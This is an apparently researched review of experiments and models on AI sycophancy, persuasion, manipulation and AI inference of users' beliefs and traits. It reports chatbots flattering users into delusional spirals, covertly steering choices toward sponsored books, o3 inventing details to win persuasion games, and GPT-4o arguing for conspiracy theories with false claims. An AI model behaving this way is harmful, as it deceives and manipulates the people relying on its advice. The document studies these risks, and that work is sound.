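Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a rule, rated how likely it was to be correct from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1.

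One version of the chatbot had instructions to pick sequences that fit the participant's guess (such as 8-10-12), and a second had instructions to pick sequences that broke it (such as 2-8-14). Both kinds of sequence obeyed the true rule. A third version used a fixed list of random even numbers, and a fourth had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
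|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. About 70% of the random-sequence group still failed to find it, but they had learned to doubt their first guess.

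A fifth chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Flattery may therefore do less damage than a biased choice of examples. However, the difference in discovery rates between people shown sequences that fit their guesses and people shown sequences that broke them was too small to be statistically reliable. In addition, 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The task was also short and abstract, with little at stake.

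### Delusional spirals

An error can compound over a longer conversation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why some people come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things. They simulated a user who starts out giving a 50% probability to each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe.

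In each round, the decision-maker states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes an answer, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 60%, and reports on one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever report, true or false, would most increase her belief in what she just said. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly. She assumes the chatbot is always honest and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule. A spiral is "catastrophic" if she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds.

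In 10,000 simulated conversations at each value of π, such spirals were very rare with an honest chatbot. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of users ended up deluded. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reran the model with 50 rounds and found a rate of 44.5% at π = 0.8. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. At every value of π above zero, it deluded fewer people than the chatbot that tailored its reports, so matching reports to opinions does harm beyond that of the falsehoods themselves.

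Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, because it could still choose which true fact to report. Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic but can't lie. When the user states the false answer, it can find a true fact that supports her answer 64% of the time, since it fails only if both pieces of evidence point to the truth. When she states the true answer, it can do so 84% of the time. Her belief in the truth therefore tends to rise when it is above about 29% and fall when it is below. Most users who start at 50% come to believe the truth, but in a long enough conversation, an unlucky run early on would bring about 15% of them to 99% confidence in the false answer.

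Records of real conversations show a similar loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which users had developed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Because the analysis used only conversations that went wrong, it can't show how often this happens.

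### Pleasing and steering

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot tries to validate the user's latest statement, without steering her toward any particular conclusion. If she becomes convinced of something false, that is unintended. A regulator that wants deposits to stay in the bank also takes account of a depositor's view, but it does so to persuade her to leave her money there. The table compares the two for a depositor who thinks the regulator can't see her signal.

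| What the advisor really does | How often she stays | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes it does | 69.3% | 0.257 |
| Agrees with her signal | 50% | 0.165 |
| Says "stay" every time | 100% | −0.05 |

The agreeable advisor makes her overconfident but does not change her choices, so she earns what she would have earned from her signal alone. Overconfidence hurts her when it pushes her belief past the threshold at which her choice changes. A depositor who would gain only 0.3 by staying with a solvent bank needs to be 77% sure it is solvent before staying, so on her own she always runs. If an advisor echoes her good signals and she takes this as confirmation, she stays half the time and loses 0.045 on average.

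Better evidence helps a decision-maker whose advisor agrees with her, because the advisor will then agree with the truth more often. It doesn't help her against the regulator as long as she obeys, because she stays whatever her signal. A researcher can detect steering in the average choice, because it pushes everyone the same way. But an agreeable advisor pushes people in whichever direction they were already leaning, so the researcher will miss the effect without asking each person beforehand which way they lean.

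In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting stock prices and sharing with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet it moved people away from their leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among participants who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would widen this gap.

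Where there was a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think it gave enough useful information to outweigh its bias. A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, supports this because it weakened the effect until the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann's findings are the best evidence against expecting ordinary sycophancy to distort most decisions. They are compatible with the results of the number game, where the chatbot's sequences were the only new evidence and people needed to see ones that didn't fit their guess. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, a chatbot could help by explaining the problem or raising a point the participant had missed. Each conversation was also about a single decision, whereas a spiral takes many rounds on the same question.

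Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found a much larger effect of steering in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book from it. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was told to persuade, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any bias.

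The harm to the participants was harder to find. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others when offered a dollar for it. After learning about the sponsorship, about five more in every hundred gave it up. The choice between two novels may matter little, unlike the choice between a solvent and an insolvent bank.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open persuasion, which the listener can judge on its merits, from manipulation, in which the advisor pursues a goal she hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. In 1,035 conversations about everyday problems, existing methods for spotting manipulative tactics didn't predict how far people's beliefs moved. A filter that flags suspicious wording may therefore miss the conversations that change people's minds most.

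### How much suspicion helps

Suppose the depositor begins to wonder whether the regulator says "stay" about every bank. Under the policy she had assumed, a bad signal leaves her exactly indifferent between staying and running, so the slightest suspicion makes her run. She then stays only when her signal is good and is back to 0.165.

She needs more suspicion to stop following "stay" on a bad signal if she started with a higher opinion of the regulator. If she otherwise expects it to tell the truth, she follows "stay" until she thinks it at least 38.6% likely that the message is automatic. A truthful regulator would say "stay" for half of all banks, so if her suspicion starts at 10%, three "stay" messages in a row raise it to 47%. But if the regulator is honest, she would earn 0.315 instead of 0.45 by running whenever her signal is bad.

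Chandra and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a user who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic and estimates π as the conversation goes on. She was deluded far less often than a trusting user. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the chart of her results goes up only to 1.5%, while the chart for trusting users goes up to 60%. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became rarer at higher values because constant agreement is easy to notice. When the chatbot could report only true facts, its bias was harder to detect, and it deluded her more often than a chatbot that could lie.

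Bayes's rule keeps these rates low. If a user starts at 50% and chatbots vary in the way she expects, she can reach 99% confidence in a false answer at most about 1% of the time. Otherwise, the answers she holds with 99% confidence would be wrong more than 1% of the time. The rates near 50% occur only among users who mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an honest one. The "ideal Bayesians" in the study's title thus include people who reason perfectly from a false belief about their advisor.

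A suspicious user still lacks the evidence that an honest advisor would have given her. In Konigsberg's simulations, a user talks to a chatbot and then to a friend. At π = 0.8, the friend's average belief in the truth is 9.8 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been honest, or 9.4 points lower if the user was suspicious. Konigsberg concludes that suspicious users protect themselves but pass on a hidden bias. But much of the loss seems to occur simply because a user who rightly discounts nearly everything she hears learns little, and so has little to tell her friend.

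The depositor doesn't need to know how the regulator tailors its messages if she knows how often it misleads her. Suppose she has a reliable record showing that it tells her "stay" for every solvent bank and for 38.6% of insolvent ones. If she follows every message, she earns 0.257, even if the regulator gives false reassurances only when her signal is bad. The record has to be her own, because a regulator could mislead depositors in 38.6% of insolvent cases overall while always saying "stay" to those who never check.

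Real people often fail to use what they know about an advisor. Salvi and colleagues warned participants that a chatbot would promote some books, and they labeled each promoted book. Participants knew that the advice was biased but not how much to discount it, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than without the warning.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants knew that the information they saw depended on their own guess. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and numbers from the other side only if it needed them to reach a total of three. Participants had to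 answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

In one round, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. They could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100, and therefore about 70 on average, so the best estimate was 110. Their average answer was 119. A control group that saw "70" in place of each missing number answered 110. Many participants averaged only the numbers on the screen, while many others corrected exactly for the missing ones.

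Telling participants the true answer after each round didn't reduce the error. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half, which suggests that many of them could have made the correction but hadn't thought to.

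## Experiments with people: does knowing the target help the persuader?

In theory, a persuader does better the more it knows about its target. The regulator, for example, kept the depositor in the bank most often when it could see her signal, and least often when it didn't realise she had one. Researchers can test this on real people by giving only some persuaders facts about their targets. Knowing a person's age and job often helps little. Knowing her reasons for a belief may help more, but none of the experiments below compares the two directly.

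### A game of selective disclosure

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced MindGames, a game in which a persuader tries to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, for example the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and it picks the proposal that looks best given the effects it knows.

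At the start, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, say C. If the target knew all nine facts, it would choose B, which the persuader doesn't want either. To get the target to choose A, the persuader has to reveal some of the missing facts and withhold others. Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust. The persuader might win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If the persuader also reveals that B speeds up development and raises trust, the target chooses B.

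Two of the nine facts are needed, two would spoil the result and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, therefore wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both needed facts then come up. Their product peaks at 7.5%, with six facts.

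In the first experiments the target was a bot. It answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. It also believed every fact the persuader mentioned and inferred nothing from the persuader's choice of facts, so it was easier to mislead than a depositor who knows the regulator's message policy. The persuader could see what the bot knew and valued in one condition and had to ask in the other.

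OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when it could see this information, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a later OpenAI model, o3, over about 200 games in each condition. It won 65% of games when the bot's knowledge and values were visible and 6% when they were hidden. The 124 human persuaders from the first study had won 22% with the information visible and 29% with it hidden.

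o3 was much better than people at working out which facts would change the bot's mind, but much worse at first finding out what it needed to know. With the information hidden, o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. People's results also varied widely, with some winning every game they played and others winning none.

### Human targets

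Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In the second experiment (152 participants), each target received a set of values to act on and earned a dollar for choosing the proposal that was best under those values. In the third (79 participants), targets acted on their own opinions, which a survey had measured beforehand. Persuaders who could see the target's side saw some of the target's survey answers.

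| Target | o3, target's knowledge and values visible | o3, hidden | Human persuader, visible | Human persuader, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing a role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own opinions | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

o3 won half its games against people playing a role without seeing what they knew or wanted, and it asked them only 0.4 questions per game. One reason is that people volunteer information. For example, a target who asks which plan is best for the environment reveals what she values. But this can't be the main reason, because the bot would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games if it had received the same facts. People also responded to arguments that the bot ignored. In published conversations, o3 added details that weren't in the game, such as turbines that double as reefs and a 2% royalty for coastal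 towns.

These targets chose reasonably well given the facts they had. In the role-playing games, 61% made the same choice the bot would have made, 20% made a different choice that looked equally good, and 19% made one that was better for them. When two proposals tied, the bot kept its first preference, whereas a person might choose the one the persuader wanted because doing so didn't leave them worse off. Some of o3's success may therefore reflect politeness. But the targets' average bonus was only nine cents, which shows that they rarely found the proposal that was really best for them.

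The evidence that o3 gained from seeing a human target's knowledge and values is weaker than the table suggests. The difference in the second experiment, 66% against 51%, was not statistically significant, with 35 games in one condition and 43 in the other. In the bank example, seeing the depositor's signal rather than only knowing about it raises the regulator's success by 9 percentage points. An experiment would need about 350 games in each condition to detect a gain of that size reliably.

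The gap in the third experiment is much larger, but it comes from 18 games with the information visible and 23 with it hidden. Moore and colleagues had dropped more than 70% of o3's games because the target's first choice didn't fit the values that the survey implied. When they put those games back, the gap was no longer significant. The finding that o3 beats human persuaders when both can see the target's information is more secure, because it holds with or without the dropped games. The experiment also reveals the target's knowledge and values together, so it can't separate any gain from knowing her evidence from any gain from knowing her preferences.

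The o3 model dates from April 2025, so its 6% may not reflect how well current models would do. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested a related skill, planning a series of actions that will leave other agents with particular beliefs. GPT-5 completed about 80% of these tasks, more than the human participants did. The tasks involved no persuasive conversation, so they don't show whether newer models have become better at getting information from people. An advisor that remembers months of conversation may not need that skill, because it starts with much of the information that o3 used well when given it.

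### Persuasion from a profile

Most trials of personalised persuasion give the AI a profile of the person, including facts such as age, education and political party. The best-known success is a 2025 experiment led by Salvi in which people held short online debates with either a human or GPT-4. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 with demographic facts about its opponent was more persuasive than a human in roughly two thirds of debates. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But that figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of the profile with any advantage GPT-4 had without one.

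Studies that compare an AI given a profile of the person with the same AI without one have mostly found smaller effects. The largest, by Hackenburg and co-authors in 2025, had 77,000 participants and covered political issues in the UK. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it tested three ways of tailoring arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes: instructing the model, training it further on examples, and using a reward model that scored messages for the particular person. All three had small effects compared with changes in the model's training and rhetorical strategy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that the number of facts in the model's answers mattered far more than tailoring.

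Personalisation can also look effective when it isn't. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of election experiments by Lin and co-authors. In the first three, the chatbot knew every participant's political preferences, and a later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the chatbot's most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot didn't personalise its answers, and found no significant difference between that group and the personalised one.

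Yazan and colleagues ran their own trial with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier, and experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. After deciding whether to approve this budget, they talked to an assistant running GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them through analogies to their work, studies or hobbies. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version included praise and emojis.

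The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, as did warmth alone, but an assistant that was both tailored and warm did about as well as the plain one. There was no detectable difference between versions in what people decided, and with each one, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the weakening effect of tailoring was no longer significant when Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability.

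Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found the opposite with the same model. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, using the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments each time. For half the participants, it linked every argument to their age, job, income, household or values. For example, it might tell a cautious investor that she would prefer a company that lasts to a quick profit.

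With these links, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Participants realised that the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as any more correct or trustworthy. Adapting the AI's tone to a participant's personality had no reliable effect. The profile's extra influence on participants' decisions showed only in the rankings. With or without the profile, the AI raised people's stated likelihood of investing in its first choice, compared with its last, by 27 to 28 points.

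The two trials' results probably differ because the personal facts were relevant to the decision only in the second. A hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, so an analogy to it doesn't strengthen the argument. An investor's income and time horizon do affect which share suits her, so a message that mentions these facts can contain a better argument. If this explanation is right, some of the influence in the second trial may have been good advice, although the AI would have argued just as readily for any other ranking.

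Tailoring a message to the wrong profile can be worse than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Appeals written for the recipient's own profile raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, while appeals written for someone else's profile raised less in both. A persuader that is unsure of its guesses about a person may therefore do best to ignore them. Pooling past trials can't yet show how much profiles help in general, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation.

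### Answering a person's own reasons

An advisor can learn someone's evidence, which a profile of her traits doesn't contain, by asking why she believes something. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used this approach with people who believed conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory and explained what made it convincing, and GPT-4 then answered those points in a conversation. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had assumed that such beliefs serve psychological needs and that evidence wouldn't change them.

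*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,193 Americans, that changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and their average starting rating was about 81.

| What happened in the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| The AI argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
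| It tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| It kept its answers short | 13.8 points |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants knew it would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| It tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |
| **Second experiment** | |
| The AI argued against the theory with evidence | 14.6 points |
| It sent one tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 points |
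| It discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 points |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the AI turned to stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, which had little effect. The first experiment could have missed differences of less than about 6 points, so some of the other features may matter somewhat. A back-and-forth conversation may also add a little, since a single message produced an estimated 79% of the full effect. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was large even among those with little trust.

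Warning participants that the AI wanted to change their minds had little effect, much as with the sponsored books. Those who were warned still lowered their belief by 9.1 points, not reliably less than the others. Here they had no reason to resist, because the AI was using real evidence against theories that were mostly false.

Every version that argued against a theory addressed the participant's own theory, so the experiments don't show how much the tailoring contributed. A related study, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing this. The researchers recruited people in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Some participants discussed their own theory of the event with an AI, while others read a fixed list of the known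 facts or talked to an AI about something else.

The conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump study, which had 472 participants, and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk study, which had 1,042. The list did only about 1 point better than a chat about an unrelated topic. These results don't show that facts work only when they answer what a person thinks, because the AI was also trying to persuade, could reply to objections and used arguments that weren't on the list. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories and more often urged people not to draw conclusions yet.

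Conversations of this kind don't seem to make people better at checking claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the conversations lowered participants' belief in false stories but did not lastingly improve their ability to tell true stories from false ones.

### Arguing for the false side

An advisor that can find the right evidence against a false belief might be just as good at supporting one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, about nine in ten of the theories were false.

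| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Clearly false claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

On average, arguing for the truth gave the AI no advantage when it was free to make things up. People it talked into a theory also found it more informative, and its arguments stronger, than people it talked out of one did. But very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

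Telling the model to be accurate removed about two thirds of the rise in belief and hardly affected the fall. The remaining rise may come from the few false claims the model still made, or from true facts that it selected to favour the theory, as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. When another AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started, but participants got that correction only because the researchers knew that the AI had misled them.

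Newer models may refuse such requests. GPT-5.2 almost never agreed to promote a conspiracy theory, whereas ordinary GPT-4o tried to in 97% of conversations. Such refusals protect people against well-known falsehoods, but they probably do less for a depositor or an official who gets slanted advice about an ordinary decision, because that advice involves no well-known falsehood that would trigger a refusal.

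### Profiles or reasons

The theory predicts these mixed results for profiles. Knowing more about a person helps an advisor only if it changes the best message to send her. A capable model's standard argument already contains the points that persuade most people, and knowing her age or party will seldom lead to a better argument. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly reports, in its review of the field, that tailored messages sometimes beat generic ones but that tailoring adds little to a strong generic prompt.

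Knowing a person's reasons is more likely to change the message. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, while someone who distrusts the photographs needs different evidence. Evidence drives the effect in the conspiracy experiments, and which evidence is relevant depends on the person's reasons, so learning those reasons plausibly helps. People whose belief had fallen also tended to credit facts and logic that addressed their own claims.

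The experiments don't rule out that the AI persuaded people because it knows a great deal about each theory, and would have done almost as well given only the theory's name. The trial with drug companies doesn't settle this, because the AI saw every participant's stated reasons, with or without a profile. Researchers could test this by giving the AI either a participant's own reasons or those of another person who believes the same theory. If the effect were equally large in both cases, an advisor would gain little from knowing the decision-maker's own evidence.

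### Experts and serious decisions

In the conspiracy experiments, the AI had far more information about the subject than the people it talked to, and their evidence was mostly public material covered in its training. An expert may have evidence that the AI lacks, such as a confidential report or a conversation with a colleague. The AI can respond to that evidence only if she mentions it, and she may be able to tell when the response is wrong. None of these experiments gave the target reliable private evidence on a question with a known answer and then varied whether the AI had access to that evidence.

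Participants also had little to lose. The flood barrier was fictional, the investors bought nothing, and a target in MindGames stood to gain a dollar. People responsible for a real decision may read advice more carefully, ask others about it and take longer than ten minutes, or they may be busy and rely on the AI more.

The limited evidence on expertise is mixed. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues found signs that less experienced investors were easier to influence. Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow it when it disagreed with the experts, even though they thought it less competent. Both studies relied on people's descriptions of themselves, and neither compared professionals with other people.

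The trial with drug companies may matter most for experts, because the researchers chose three companies that were about equally good investments. Personal facts about the participants changed how they ranked the companies but did not improve their opinion of the AI. Clear cases seldom need an advisor, and the questions that reach a central bank committee or a hospital board are often close. A small push could decide them, and a researcher who checked only whether the decision was defensible would not detect that push.

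## Tests of AI models: inferring users' views and changing advice to fit

In most of the experiments above, researchers gave the AI a profile of the person or asked her to explain her reasons. In ordinary use, an AI advisor has to work out what she thinks from what she writes. A model could correctly guess a depositor's opinion of a bank and still give her the same advice it gives everyone else. It could also agree with an opinion she stated outright, without inferring anything.

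### Inferring traits and politics from text

In 2023, Staab and co-authors showed that language models could infer personal attributes from people's Reddit posts with high accuracy. Later studies have tested whether models can infer people's politics, and whether they can infer personal attributes from conversations with chatbots.

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote on other subjects. The sample included 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and 1,992 Reddit users whose party the researchers inferred from the partisan forum where their comments were well received. GPT-4o guessed the party behind each text and rated its confidence. For each person, the researchers then took a majority vote among the guesses with the highest confidence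 ratings.

This gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit. Random guessing would score 0.5, and guesses from one Reddit text at a time scored 0.61. Posts about religion or health revealed more than posts about sport or music. The Reddit figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because everyone in that sample had earned the approval of fellow partisans and so was probably easy to classify.

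An advisor can benefit from guesses that aren't very accurate. Suppose the depositor's signal is right 70% of the time, and the regulator can't see it but can guess whether it was good or bad with 80% accuracy. The regulator's best policy then keeps her in the bank 78% of the time, compared with 69.3% with no guess and 78.5% if it saw the signal. She earns 0.165, so she loses everything she had gained by hiding her signal. She would lose just as much if the guess were only 60% accurate, although she would stay less often (73.8%). When her signal is 70% accurate, the regulator is close to giving up on persuading depositors with bad signals to stay even without a guess, so a poor guess is enough to make giving up worthwhile.

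However, guessing someone's party is a different task from guessing what a friend told them, and chat histories reveal some traits better than others. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that an AI filter flagged as explicitly stating who the user was, then had an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, infer users' traits from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 for country (against 0.26 for always guessing the most common answer), 0.76 for gender (against 0.52) and 0.51 for age group (against 0.23). The model usually needed only the first 5% of a history to settle on the right country or gender.

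The model did worse on politics, scoring 0.52 when it tried to infer which way 212 of the Indian participants leaned in the 2024 general election. The score was 0.46 using their Google searches and 0.29 using the videos they had watched.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It associated technical questions with men, fluent English with Americans and modern interests with the young, so it mistook about half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and failed to identify anyone aged 45 or over. An advisor that relied on such guesses would tailor its messages well for users who fit the stereotypes and badly for others. A female engineer in Lahore might be safer from a manipulative advisor than a male engineer in California, but she would also get worse help from an honest one.

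### Inferring beliefs and choices

Fewer studies test whether models can infer what a person believes about the question at hand. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels 504 persuasive conversations turn by turn with the listener's attitude and beliefs about the proposal. A small open model with extra guidance identified the beliefs 22.8% better than GPT-5 and the attitudes 1.2% better. Because the labels record doubts and preferences that the listener has expressed, the test measures how well a model tracks what the listener has said, not how well it would guess at evidence she has kept to herself. In MindGames, o3 was poor at getting a bot to reveal such information.

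Simulations of people are more accurate when they start from a long interview. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 85% for simulated people that Park and co-authors built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 participants. This means the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Someone simulating a central banker would usually have to work from speeches and votes instead.

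### Estimates inside the model

A model may also form an estimate of its user without stating it. In 2024, Yida Chen and co-authors looked for such estimates in Llama 2 using probes, which are simple classifiers that read the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Their probes identified a user's age, gender, education and social status with 91% to 98% accuracy.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that the probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier that only counted words and letter sequences reached 91% to 98% accuracy on the same users' messages. Language models had played the users, and their word choice revealed the correct answer. The probes may therefore have detected the wording rather than an estimate of the user. Llama 2 may still have had such an estimate, but the probes' accuracy can't show whether it did.

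Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the estimate and seeing whether the answers change too. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. Their method uses two frozen copies of the same model. The first reads a real conversation, and the second sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether her politics are left, right or something else. If *h* is the first copy's internal state after reading the conversation, the method compresses it to a list of 128 numbers and adds the result to the second copy's state *s*:

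*v* = *Ah*, and then *s*′ = *s* + *Bv*

Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, until the second copy gives nearly the same answers about the user as a copy that was given the conversation. All of the second copy's information about her must then have come through *v*, so the researchers can edit *v* to change the model's assumptions.

In Llama 3.1, edits of this kind changed the model's answer about the user in 78% of cases. Edits of the same size to the full internal state changed it in 21%, and random edits in 13%. When Holmov and colleagues lowered the model's estimate of a user's income, it recommended cheaper travel, and when they changed its estimate of her intentions, it became more or less willing to help. These edits were not very precise, since changing the estimate of one trait also changed the model's answers about other traits 37% of the time.

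Holmov and colleagues measured what models assumed about 13 user traits, including whether a user trusts AI, what kind of evidence she prefers and whether she wants the truth or confirmation. A persuader would want to know all of these, but the researchers had no way to check whether the models' assumptions were right. Larger commercial models also carry such information. In a study published in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for research on the inner workings of its models, researchers trained copies of three Claude models to describe their internal states in words, and the descriptions mentioned user traits such as gender.

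### Agreeing with a stated view

Sycophancy is easier to test than inference, because researchers can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. The hard part is deciding how much the answer should change. Suppose a model estimates a 50% probability that a bank is solvent, and a depositor who is right about such things 70% of the time says it is insolvent. The model should lower its estimate to 30%, because the depositor's opinion is evidence.

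Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, dealt with this by adding a third version of each question, in which somebody else holds the opinion. They asked models to estimate how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was acceptable in a given country. In one version the prompt contained no opinion, in another a named person believed in a particular answer, and in the last the user did. If *p* is the model's estimate when the other person holds the view, and *p*′ its estimate when the user does, the measure of sycophancy is the change in log odds:

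ln[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] − ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

| Model | Shift when another person holds the view | Further shift when the user holds it | What the further shift does to an estimate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

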